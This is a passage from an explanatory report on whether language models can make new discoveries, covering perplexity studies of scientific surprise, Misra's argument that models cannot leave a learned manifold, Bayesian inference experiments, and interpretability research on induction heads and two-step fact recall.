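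These results are compatible with the doubling of the odds in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. One odd word can considerably change the perplexity of a short expression, but a story's perplexity averages over every sentence. The readers also rated the human and machine-written stories as about equally creative (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). That differs from the professional writers' judgement, perhaps because forum posts are an easier standard to meet than *New Yorker* fiction.

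Language models cannot yet reliably replace these scores. The open model used as the judge in the 2026 study gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity. Saakyan and colleagues had more success with GPT-5, which identified novel expressions far better than chance but was poor at finding those that did not fit.

### Surprise and success in scientific papers

Stories can be original without being true, so research papers are a closer test of whether perplexity detects discoveries. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of about two million papers with four small open models. To rule out memorisation, they used only papers published after each model's training data ended, although some may have circulated earlier as preprints. The models largely agreed on which abstracts were surprising,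 with rank correlations of at least 0.93.

Eleven scholars nominated 33 papers that they considered surprising and 20 that they did not. Under Llama-3-8B, the surprising papers had an average perplexity of 13.20, against 9.63 for the others. Zhang and Evans also scored 33 papers from year-end lists of breakthroughs and discoveries, including those of *Nature* and *Physics World*, and up to 354 papers that journals had retracted:

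| Scoring model | All science papers | Breakthroughs | Retracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.62 | 18.70 | 15.61 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.58 | 14.31 | 12.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.19 | 11.79 | 11.99 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 10.42 | 13.30 | 12.06 |

The breakthroughs and the retracted papers both have above-average perplexity under every model. The breakthroughs average higher than the retracted papers under three models and slightly lower under Llama. Because both groups score high, perplexity is a poor guide to which surprising papers are sound, although neither a retraction nor a place on a year-end list proves whether a claim was true. Perplexity is also a poor way to find breakthroughs. Under Llama, roughly 318,000 papers, or 17.8% of the collection, score higher than the average for the papers on *Nature*'s list.

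Perplexity is only weakly linked to peer review outcomes. Among about 8,000 conference papers, the correlation between the logarithm of perplexity and the average rating was 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the model, so perplexity explains at most about half a percent of the variation in ratings. Reviewers disagreed more about high-perplexity papers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. In a separate set of 297,101 journal papers scored with GPT-2, high-perplexity papers were more likely to be accepted either very slowly or very quickly. The link with fast acceptance was stronger, which does not fit well with the idea that reviewers are harder on surprising work.

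The difference was somewhat clearer for award-winning papers. At seven AI conferences in 2024, the 127 papers with awards had an average perplexity 0.20 to 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other 10,639. The association remained when Zhang and Evans controlled for venue and abstract length.

In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers appeared more often in both the top 5% and the bottom 5% of journals, ranked by how often other papers cite their recent articles. After controls for field, date and abstract length, perplexity about 2.7 times higher (one unit on the logarithmic scale) went with roughly double the odds of publication in a top journal, but only 12% to 37% higher odds for a bottom journal. In mathematics, however, higher perplexity went with slightly lower odds of publication in a top journal, and in the arts and humanities the odds were more than two thirds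 lower.

Citations do not yet support the "transformative impact" in the paper's title. Early citations rose slightly with perplexity and then fell sharply, and within the top journals, papers with higher perplexity received fewer citations. Zhang and Evans interpret this as delayed recognition of surprising ideas. They may be right, but the papers date from 2023 or later, so their citations could not show whether recognition would come. High-perplexity papers also cited, and were cited by, a wider range of disciplines. This could reflect new combinations of ideas, or just abstracts that mix the vocabularies of two fields.

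The main doubt about the study is whether perplexity responds to ideas or to wording. Zhang and Evans checked this by replacing between one and ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, and they concluded that it reflects scientific meaning. But half a standard deviation is more than the gap between award-winning and other papers, and about the same as the gap between breakthroughs and ordinary papers (0.44 to 0.68). Averaging over many papers would largely remove the effect of random rewording, but not the effect of a consistent difference in style. Synonyms also leave an abstract's sentence structure and format unchanged, so the check doesn't test whether those affect perplexity.

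The paper's own example, a materials-science abstract that proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis, has the same ambiguity. Llama gave the first token of that phrase a probability of about two in a million, which may reflect a new method or only an odd name for it.

Style could also explain why papers supported by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tended to have high perplexity, while those supported by the National Institutes of Health tended to have low perplexity. Zhang and Evans suggest that defence agencies are better at recognising unconventional research, but their analysis of funders did not control for field. The National Institutes of Health fund biomedical research, whose abstracts often follow a fixed format, and the format alone could make them easier to predict.

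### What a score can show about a claimed discovery

Suppose a language model produces a proof, and a second model, trained before the proof existed, gives the text a high perplexity. The score shows that the second model predicted the wording badly in that context. The surprisal of the decisive step would be more informative than the average. If that step had a low probability in several different wordings, the second model had probably not learned it. Tests of vintage models on later events rely on the same reasoning. Comparing the step with false alternatives in the same wording would help separate its content from its style.

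Perplexity averaged over a whole abstract is too coarse to detect novelty. Suppose a 200-token abstract has a perplexity of 9.19, the average under Llama. If a single word that reverses the finding lowers one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises only to about 9.48. The standard deviation across papers is 5.85, so the change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between abstracts. Zhang and Evans accept that their method may miss discoveries that consist of a new technique or dataset, because the text that reports them may be quite conventional.

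A new and correct proof can have low perplexity, since each line may be predictable once the right lemmas are on the page, and high perplexity can come from mistakes or awkward phrasing. Someone has to search the literature, including for other wordings of the result, to establish that it is new, and check the proof to establish that it is true. The perplexity of one text also does not show whether a model could have found the result in a feasible number of attempts, because that depends on the probability of every way of wording it.

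## The learned manifold and the argument that models cannot leave it

Some researchers argue that the internal structure of a language model limits what it can discover. During training, the model arranges what it learns into a structured region of its representation space, often called a manifold. On this view, the model can move around the region and connect distant parts of it but never leave it, so it cannot make discoveries that require new concepts. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, holds this view and has measured some of this structure.

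### What a manifold is

A manifold is a shape that resembles ordinary flat space up close. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it is nearly a straight line. The surface of the Earth is two-dimensional because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a place on it, although the Earth sits in three-dimensional space. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

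According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions. But if someone photographs a lamp on a turntable, only the angle changes from one picture to the next, so the pictures trace out a closed curve. Most points in the space are images that look like noise and are far from any photograph.

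In a language model, each point is the representation of a context, and the learned manifold is the region these points occupy. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a mathematical framework in which this manifold divides into regions that correspond to the tokens of the vocabulary.

### What researchers have measured inside models

Many features of a text, such as its language or topic, correspond to directions in representation space. To a first approximation, a representation v is a weighted sum of feature directions:

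v ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

The weight aᵢ is large when feature i is strongly present. Bhalla and colleagues relied on this kind of structure when they made models write about yoga by altering the models' activations. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, as most pairs of directions are in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), where zero means perpendicular. For d = 1,024, this is about 0.025.

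Other features are curved. *The world inside neural networks*, a survey of published research by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes circular loops for the days of the week and the months of the year, and smooth curves for historical years and for a character's position in a line of text. A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, whereas a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. The circle takes up two dimensions of the surrounding space, but its intrinsic dimension is one.

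Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for low-dimensional structure in several families of open models. They gave each model 75 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia, fiction and code. For each prompt, they recorded the last layer's value vectors at the final token, which hold the information that the network's attention mechanism passes on from that token. They then calculated how much of the variation between prompts lay along the two directions in which the vectors varied most, and repeated the measurement with prompts about mathematics only:

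| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% |

In most of these models, the vectors were much more concentrated than random vectors would be, especially for prompts on a single subject. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical prompts also had a narrower vocabulary and syntax, which may explain part of the difference.

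The percentages are only a rough guide to intrinsic dimension. Seventy-five points always fit into a flat space of 74 dimensions, so the method cannot detect more than 74, and it samples only one layer at one token. The paper also gives the share for Llama-3.2-1B on mixed prompts as 51.4% in one place and about 33% in another, and its figures for Phi-2 and Pythia-410M are inconsistent too. The measurements support the existence of low-dimensional structure better than they support any particular estimate of its size.

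### Misra's argument

*Language models* (Misra, 2025), a short statement on a Columbia website, proposes a thought experiment in which a model is trained on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. Misra claims that the model would never derive relativity, because rejecting absolute time requires "creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one". *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (Misra, 2026) uses the image of a map that shows "nothing beyond its edge".

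He develops the argument in a podcast interview with the investor Martin Casado, AI + a16z's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). Casado suggests that people reduce a complex universe to a simpler manifold and write it down, and that language models learn this manifold and are then "bound" to it. Misra agrees and adds that Einstein "had to create a new manifold". As a series of premises, the argument is roughly this:

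1. Training gives a language model a structured map of the knowledge in its data.
2. The model's outputs come from moving within this map, as it updates its probabilities on the evidence in the prompt.
3. A fundamental advance such as relativity requires a new map.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot make such an advance.

Misra grants that the model trained on old physics could refine Newtonian approximations and "connect existing results creatively". His argument therefore allows new and correct results, as long as they connect things already known.

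Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a stronger claim about the models of his time. He wrote that they had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts and were mostly doing "manifold filling". Unlike Misra's claim about what models can ever do, Wolf's is about what they had done so far, so later results could overturn it.

Misra's distinction is hard to apply after the fact. In the interview, he discusses a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The computer scientist Donald Knuth and a colleague had a model solve one case after another and keep notes on what it learned. Knuth then found a general proof. Misra says the relevant mathematics was already well represented in the model's manifold, so the model only had to find the right connection, while Knuth had to create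 a new manifold. If every success by a model counts as a connection and every failure as a missing manifold, no result could contradict the argument. A fair test has to specify in advance which discoveries need a new manifold, as the relativity example does.

### The experiments on Bayesian inference

The evidence for Misra's account of how models move within the map comes from experiments on Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to sum to one (the posterior). In Misra's example, a text begins with "protein", and whether the next word is "shake" or "synthesis" greatly changes the probabilities of the words after it.

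Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary language. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which the correct posterior is known. In one task, a random rule matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one to one. The model sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of one quarter and has an entropy of two bits.

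There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible rules. The paper reports 100,000 training samples, although its batch settings imply closer to ten million. Either way, the model could have memorised only a tiny fraction of the rules. On 2,000 new rules, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. In the paper's comparison of architectures, a network of about the same size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

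In another task, the model had to track a system that moved randomly between five hidden states. The average error was 0.000075 bits on 20-step sequences, the length used in training, but rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. In the interview, Misra agrees that the results are perfectly Bayesian, "to the digit". They are very close to Bayesian within the training range, but the growing error beyond it suggests that the model learned an approximation to the general procedure.

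Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian predictor has the lowest expected loss on such tasks. Their experiments show that a transformer can come close to this optimum. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), examines how training produces this result.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues gave open models up to eight words labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a word to classify. For five models, they compared the entropy of the prediction with the entropy from a simple Bayesian calculation. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These errors are substantial, since complete uncertainty between two labels is only one bit.

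In four of the models, the internal state's position along one main direction correlated with the Bayesian entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80 in absolute value. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information used by attention, the correlation was 0.03. One control experiment is hard to interpret. The researchers shuffled the labels among the words and assumed this removed all the evidence, but in their formula the posterior depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling does not change.

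Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the direction that tracked uncertainty was necessary for the behaviour. Removing it from five layers of Pythia-410M at once lowered its correlation with the model's uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed performance on the labelling task by less than 1%. They conclude that this structure reflects the inference but does not carry it out. If the model works about as well without the structure, it is unlikely to be what confines the model's outputs.

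Bayesian inference has one strict limit: if a hypothesis has a prior of zero, no evidence can raise it. This may be the best support for Misra's claim that models cannot go beyond their map. But in the matching task, the map contained every possible rule, including about 10¹⁸ that the model had never seen. For a model trained on the internet, nobody knows which hypotheses have a prior of zero, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim that such models compute true posteriors for natural language. None of these experiments tested whether a model could reach a new scientific concept.

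### The region of internal states is not the set of possible texts

Whether a model can leave its manifold depends partly on how the manifold is defined. If it includes every state the model could reach on any input, the model cannot leave it. If it includes only the states that occur on training text, a new prompt might take the model outside it, and finding out how often that happens would require measurement. The 75 prompts in the study of open models cannot be used to locate the boundary under either definition.

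Under both definitions, a bounded set of internal states allows a vast range of texts. Suppose a model's state can take only seven positions on a circle. A 30-token text takes the state through 30 positions, and there are 7³⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵, possible sequences. The model may make most of them very improbable, but the small number of positions does not rule them out.

Each state also gives every token some probability, so a model with a suitable vocabulary could in principle produce the original papers on relativity by random sampling. Misra's claim about unlimited computing power is therefore false if taken literally. A more reasonable reading is that the model would never find the theory by reasoning, or within a feasible number of attempts. That is a claim about probability, and the shape of the manifold does not determine whether it is true.

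Forcing the internal states away from their usual region is also unlikely to lead to discoveries. The strong alterations in the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues probably did this, and the model repeated the word "yoga" over and over. When Misra says that Einstein needed a new manifold, he means a new set of concepts. The measured manifold is a region of activation vectors, and showing that new concepts require vectors outside it would take a further argument.

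### New information in the prompt

Misra's own early work with GPT-3 shows how far a prompt can make a model's output depart from its training text. In 2020, he wanted to let cricket fans search a large database of statistics in plain English. He invented a query language and wrote about 1,500 English questions with their translations into it. For each new question, his program put the most similar examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 then translated the question. ESPN put the system into service in 2021.

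This query language was not in GPT-3's training data. At first the model gave the correct symbols very low probabilities, because it was predicting an answer in English. The probabilities rose with each example and were close to 100% by the new question. The model's weights did not change, so its outputs can depend on information that was absent from its training data.

This also counts against Casado's claim in the interview, which Misra accepts, that a model will always answer X if most of the training text supports X and a little evidence supports Y. Under Bayesian updating, a few observations can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose that Y has a prior of 0.001 and that each of four independent observations is ten times more probable under Y than under X. The odds in favour of Y become 10,000 × 0.001/0.999, or about ten to one, so Y has a posterior of 91%. A real model may give new evidence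 too little weight, but it would then be departing from the Bayesian ideal.

The cricket example is limited because Misra invented the language and GPT-3 only learned to use it. But a model can add to its own context by writing out intermediate results or keeping notes, as in the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Misra describes those notes as a makeshift substitute for updating the weights. They let later steps build on results that were in neither the training text nor the original question. It is harder to say whether a model can invent a useful concept this way.

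### How many combinations there are

Suppose that a model has learned 10,000 features and that an idea consists of five of them. The number of possible sets is

(10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷

If a training corpus had ten trillion tokens and every token came with a different set of five features, the corpus would still contain only about one in 83,000 of the possible sets. Nearly all the combinations would be new to the model, even though every feature in them was familiar.

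New combinations can also lie on the learned manifold. Suppose a model represents a date by a position on a circle of weekdays and a position on a circle of months. Together, the two circles define a doughnut-shaped surface with a point for each of the 84 weekday-month pairs. A Thursday in March would have a point on this surface even if the training text never mentioned one.

Having this many combinations does not mean that a model will find the useful ones. If one set in a billion were useful, there would be about 800 million useful sets, but a random search would need about a billion attempts on average to find one. Many sets may also be unusable, because the features exclude one another or because the network has no circuit for combining them. Nor does a list of features fully specify an idea, since a theorem and its converse can involve the same five concepts. With so many combinations,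 familiar parts still leave new things to say, but the chance of finding a good combination depends on how well training and reasoning guide the search.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Misra describes the limit of language models as a boundary between "sophisticated interpolation and genuine discovery". In its simplest sense, interpolation means estimating a value between known points, while extrapolation means going beyond them. With many dimensions, "between" needs a definition, and the usual one relies on the convex hull. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In general, a new point z is in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ if

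z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

for some weights aᵢ that are zero or positive and sum to one.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiments that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls within the convex hull of the training data. If extrapolation means making predictions outside that hull, machine learning systems extrapolate nearly all the time, including when they perform well on ordinary data.

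A calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 training points and one new point, all with independent random coordinates from the same distribution. On any one coordinate, the chance that the new point has the smallest or largest of the 101 values is 2/101, so it lies within the training range about 98% of the time. To be in the convex hull, it has to lie within the range on every coordinate. The chance of being in the hull is therefore at most 13.5% with 100 coordinates, and at most about one in 22,000 with 500. The true chances are lower, since the hull leaves out most of the box that these ranges define. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point almost never lies in the hull if there are more dimensions than training points.

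In this example the new point is an extrapolation, but it is not out of distribution because it comes from the same distribution as the training points.

These results depend on the kind of space the data occupy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) states that generalisation requires extrapolation when the data have a high intrinsic dimension, because most of the volume is close to the boundary. For example, the outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. But if the data lie along a straight line through a thousand-dimensional space, almost every new point falls between two old ones. The manifold hypothesis therefore makes it less clear that models must extrapolate.

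The convex hull definition also counts a trivial step along a curve as extrapolation, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension is one. A new point on a circle is always outside the convex hull of other points on the circle, because the hull is a polygon inside the circle. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, though, the new point is outside the hull by at most five millionths of the radius, and most people would say that it lies between its neighbours.

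*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a feature space of 64 dimensions, though it describes the extent as limited. This counts against the possible reply that a network interpolates in its own feature space, which has fewer dimensions than the raw data. The evidence concerns images, however. Whether a language model interpolates would also depend on which layer's vectors were used to represent a text.

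The claim that a model "only interpolates" therefore needs a definition of interpolation that doesn't rely on the convex hull. It could mean that a model succeeds only on inputs that closely resemble particular training examples. The matching task contradicts this for small transformers, at least if resemblance means having seen a similar rule, because the model handled new random rules almost perfectly. The claim could also mean that a model only combines primitives it has learned. That may be true, but much original mathematics would then count as interpolation too. Extrapolating beyond the convex hull is also not an achievement in itself, since an ordinary image classifier does it with almost every new picture.

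### Whether new science needs a new map

Misra uses two measures of information to explain why a new map is needed. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a sequence is, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The digits of π look random if judged only by their frequencies, but a short program generates them all. Misra holds that deep learning finds statistical correlations but does not yet find short programs. Einstein, by contrast, found one compact equation that accounted for many separate observations.

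The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because training on prediction can reward finding short rules. A predictor that learned the program for π would achieve a lower loss than one that learned only the frequencies of digits. In Misra's own experiment, a network of 2.67 million parameters could not have stored a table of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matching rules, so its near-perfect results suggest that it learned a compact procedure for eliminating outputs that had already appeared.

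Learning that procedure took a very large number of examples, all from one type of task. Einstein worked from a few anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, without thousands of solved cases to learn from. Misra argues more convincingly that current models lack a data-efficient way to build causal models, which would let them predict what would happen if conditions changed. This claim is about how current models learn, and it could be true whether or not their representations lie on a manifold.

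The relativity example also assumes that a new map cannot come from operations on an old one. Berzanskis, in *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?*, argues that Einstein worked almost entirely inside language, through thought experiments about riding alongside a beam of light or falling in an elevator. In this account, he reached a new structure by manipulating existing representations. The claim about language is debatable, since Einstein may have relied on mental images or physical intuition that a text-trained model lacks. But if the account is even partly right, a new conceptual structure can result from many steps that each use familiar concepts.

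Misra's premises therefore do not show that a language model could never take those steps. They also do not show how probable the steps are, or whether a model would recognise that the old concepts had failed. Researchers could begin to answer these questions only by testing models that lack the later theory.

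## How trained networks combine what they have learned

To combine two pieces of knowledge, a language model has to pass the result of one operation to another. A transformer can do this internally while it computes a single token, or it can write an intermediate result into its text and then use it. Researchers have traced the internal route in a few tasks, such as copying an unfamiliar sequence and answering a question that requires two facts. Their best evidence comes from interventions, in which they change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. Correlations are weaker evidence because a network can hold information that has little effect on its answer. For example, Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction with almost no effect.

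### How layers pass information to one another

A transformer keeps a vector, known as the residual stream, for every token in the context. At first this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

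A layer has two parts. Its feedforward network works on each position separately and seems to supply much of the model's factual knowledge. Its attention heads move information between positions. If x_t is the vector at the current position and x_u the vector at an earlier one, a head computes a score for the pair:

score(t, u) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_u

A softmax turns the scores for all the available positions into weights a(t, u) that sum to one. The head then adds this to the current vector:

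Σ_u a(t, u) W_OV x_u

Training sets the numbers in W_QK and W_OV. W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what information it takes from them. Two heads in different layers can work together if the earlier head's W_OV writes information that the later head's W_QK uses.

### Copying a sequence the model has never seen

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and, much later, A B again. C is a good guess for the next token even if nobody has ever written A B C before. A table of phrase counts could not make this guess, since it has no entry for the phrase. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, examined how a small transformer does it with two attention layers:

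1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" adds information about the preceding token to each position. The vector at C now also encodes that B came before it.
2. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the final B gives most of its weight to the position that encodes "B came before", which is the position of C.
3. The induction head copies information about C to the final position, which makes C the most probable next token.

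This works for arbitrary tokens because of how the two matrices multiply. The first head writes W_OV x_{u−1} at position u, where x_{u−1} is the vector of the preceding token. The score that this contributes in the second layer is

x_tᵀ W_QK W_OV x_{u−1}

After training, the product W_QK W_OV was roughly a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise. This makes the score roughly λ(x_t · x_{u−1}). Different tokens tend to have nearly perpendicular vectors, so the score is large when the current token matches the one before position u and small otherwise. If the matching position scores 8 and 59 others score 0, the softmax gives the match 98% of the weight. The calculation compares tokens without depending on which tokens they are, so it is a general rule for copying.

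A single attention layer can't apply this rule. When its head computes the scores, the vector at C encodes only C and its position, so nothing marks C as the token that followed B.

Song and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models on sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. In each sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, surrounded by random filler, and some tokens were much more common than others. For the out-of-distribution test, they made all tokens equally common and lengthened the segment to 25 tokens. At first, both models learned only token frequencies, which helped on sequences like those in training but not on the new ones. After about 2,000 training steps, the two-layer model's errors fell abruptly on both kinds of sequence, while the one-layer model never learned more than token frequencies.

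The model had trained on the same 64 tokens that appeared in the test, but their frequencies and the length of the segment were new. The exact sequence was almost certainly new too, as there are about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible segments of 25 tokens. In this report's terms, the model handled unfamiliar combinations and greater length, but the test contained no unfamiliar content.

Whether a model learned the rule depended on the variety of its training data. In another experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. With fewer than about 740 segments in the pool, the models failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools they memorised the segments. Those models made few errors on familiar segments, so testing them only on familiar segments would not have distinguished them from models that had learned the rule.

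### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Large language models also contain previous-token heads and induction heads. Song and colleagues looked for them in eight open models of roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters by feeding each model 25 random tokens, then the same 25 again. They ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to the token due to be copied, then disabled the top 50 by setting their attention weights to zero.

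One test asked the models to sort objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing examples in the prompt. In an out-of-distribution version, arbitrary symbols replaced the three category names, so a model had to work out from the examples what each symbol stood for. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the symbol version but had little effect on the ordinary one. A task about identifying people in a sentence gave similar results. Song and colleagues suggest the models can answer ordinary prompts from memorised associations but need the induction heads as well when the labels are unfamiliar.

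They also tested larger models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked examples in the prompt. For a less familiar version, they took 12 of the problems and replaced the names and objects with strings such as "@%" and the numbers with random ones. Removing 250 heads, about 5% of the total in these models, had the following effect on accuracy:

| Model and problems | Intact | Without 250 induction heads | Without 250 random heads |
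|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

The induction heads therefore have a causal role in written reasoning, perhaps because a model has to copy intermediate results from one line to the next. But accuracy fell on both versions, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts disappears here. Llama 3 also lost almost no accuracy without 100 of its induction heads, so it may have spare heads or other ways of doing the same job. The symbol version used only 12 problem templates, so its higher scores do not mean symbols make problems easier.

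### A shared subspace between layers

Song and colleagues propose that many heads share a "bridge subspace", a small set of directions in the residual stream that earlier heads write to and later heads read from. In the ideal case, the outputs of W_OV in the earlier heads span the same subspace as the inputs that W_QK responds to in the later heads. If each pair of heads used its own subspace instead, a model could combine only the operations that training had paired.

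Shuffling the W_QK matrices among a model's induction heads only slightly lowered the probability of correct copying. Replacing the same matrices with those of random heads lowered it much more. The induction heads were therefore nearly interchangeable, as expected if they share a common code.

Next, they estimated the shared subspace from the induction heads' matrices. It had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and one-twentieth of the available dimensions in the other models. Accuracy fell slightly when they edited a quarter of all the attention heads to use only the part of the residual stream inside the subspace, but it fell sharply when the same heads could use only the rest. A small part of the residual stream therefore carries nearly all the information these heads need for copying.

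A shared code could let a model combine operations that never occurred together in training. The experiments support this for copying and a few related tasks, but they do not show that a network uses one code for everything it has learned. Song and colleagues also do not explain why the subspace emerges during training.

### Recalling two facts in sequence

Copying combines operations on the text in the prompt. Combining facts from training is a different task because the intermediate result may appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also answer without recalling Texas if it had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

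*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smaller of Anthropic's production models, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers built a more interpretable substitute for the model's feedforward networks from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features active on the prompt affected one another. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the "Texas" and capital features promoted "Austin". The trace also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas", so the model used both paths at once.

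Because the trace describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

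They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer. The second step must have used the state as an input, and it worked even though the first step had not supplied that state. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less well with the steps that follow.

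The example shows that two-step recall occurs, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The fact about Dallas is also common enough that the training text may well have contained the whole two-step answer.

### Two-step recall in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested two-step recall more systematically in three later Anthropic models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. A small change to the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. To find the directions, the researchers calculated how small changes to the stream affect its final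 value, averaged the results over a thousand prompts and converted them into token scores.

In one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and h is the residual stream, the exchange is

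c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts c of "spider" and "ant" in h, and σ swaps these two amounts while the rest of h stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The test covered 50 two-step questions, each with a random replacement of the same type. The exchange produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed trials, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have found the wrong direction, especially for concepts that take more than one token to name.

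The successes could also be explained if the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", because the exchange would then change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs.

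A related possibility is that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and thinks the difference in timing makes it unlikely. He replicated the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but on some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Models may therefore identify the intermediate concept first for some questions and not others.

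An intermediate result can also be a plan. When a model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the direction for "fight" was active before the model wrote the second line. Replacing it with the direction for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

### Why a known fact may be unavailable for the second step

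Two-step recall constrains where a network can store its facts. The layers that recall the capital of Texas have to come after the layers that identify Texas. If a fact is available only in the early layers, the model may answer a direct question about it but be unable to use it as the second step.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but only through "grokking", in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. They could then answer new two-step questions about facts that had appeared in other two-step questions during training. They failed on facts they had learned only individually, because nothing in training had led the later layers to store those facts.

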